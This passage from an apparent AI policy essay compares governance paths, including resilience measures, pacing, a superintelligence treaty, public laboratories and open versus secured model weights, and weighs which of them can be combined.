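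Resilience and protective technology are compatible with every other path. They are useful even under a treaty, because somebody may break it. They fit especially well with pacing, since a delay is more valuable if people use it to install defences. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports moving resources from the riskiest research towards safety and the spread of AI's existing benefits. RAND divides AI competition into five races: to develop AGI, to use AI in the military, to adopt it in the economy, to dominate the world market and to manage its risks. A country could slow down in the first and still speed up in the other four.

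Other combinations are impossible or nearly so. A treaty against superintelligence would rule out a public laboratory that tries to build it, unless countries exempt only that laboratory, as Scher and colleagues envisage after the halt. A competing public laboratory would undermine pacing if its models were not subject to the limits on private ones. Aguirre's ban would end the industry-led path in its present form, because companies could no longer choose to build general autonomous systems.

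The sharpest conflict is over open models. The Bennett School recommends them as a source of independence, and they suit Buterin's wish for decentralisation. But Brundage's single secure project and the draft treaty both depend on keeping the most capable models secure. A government can keep a model's parameters secret and publish them later, but it can't make published parameters secret again.
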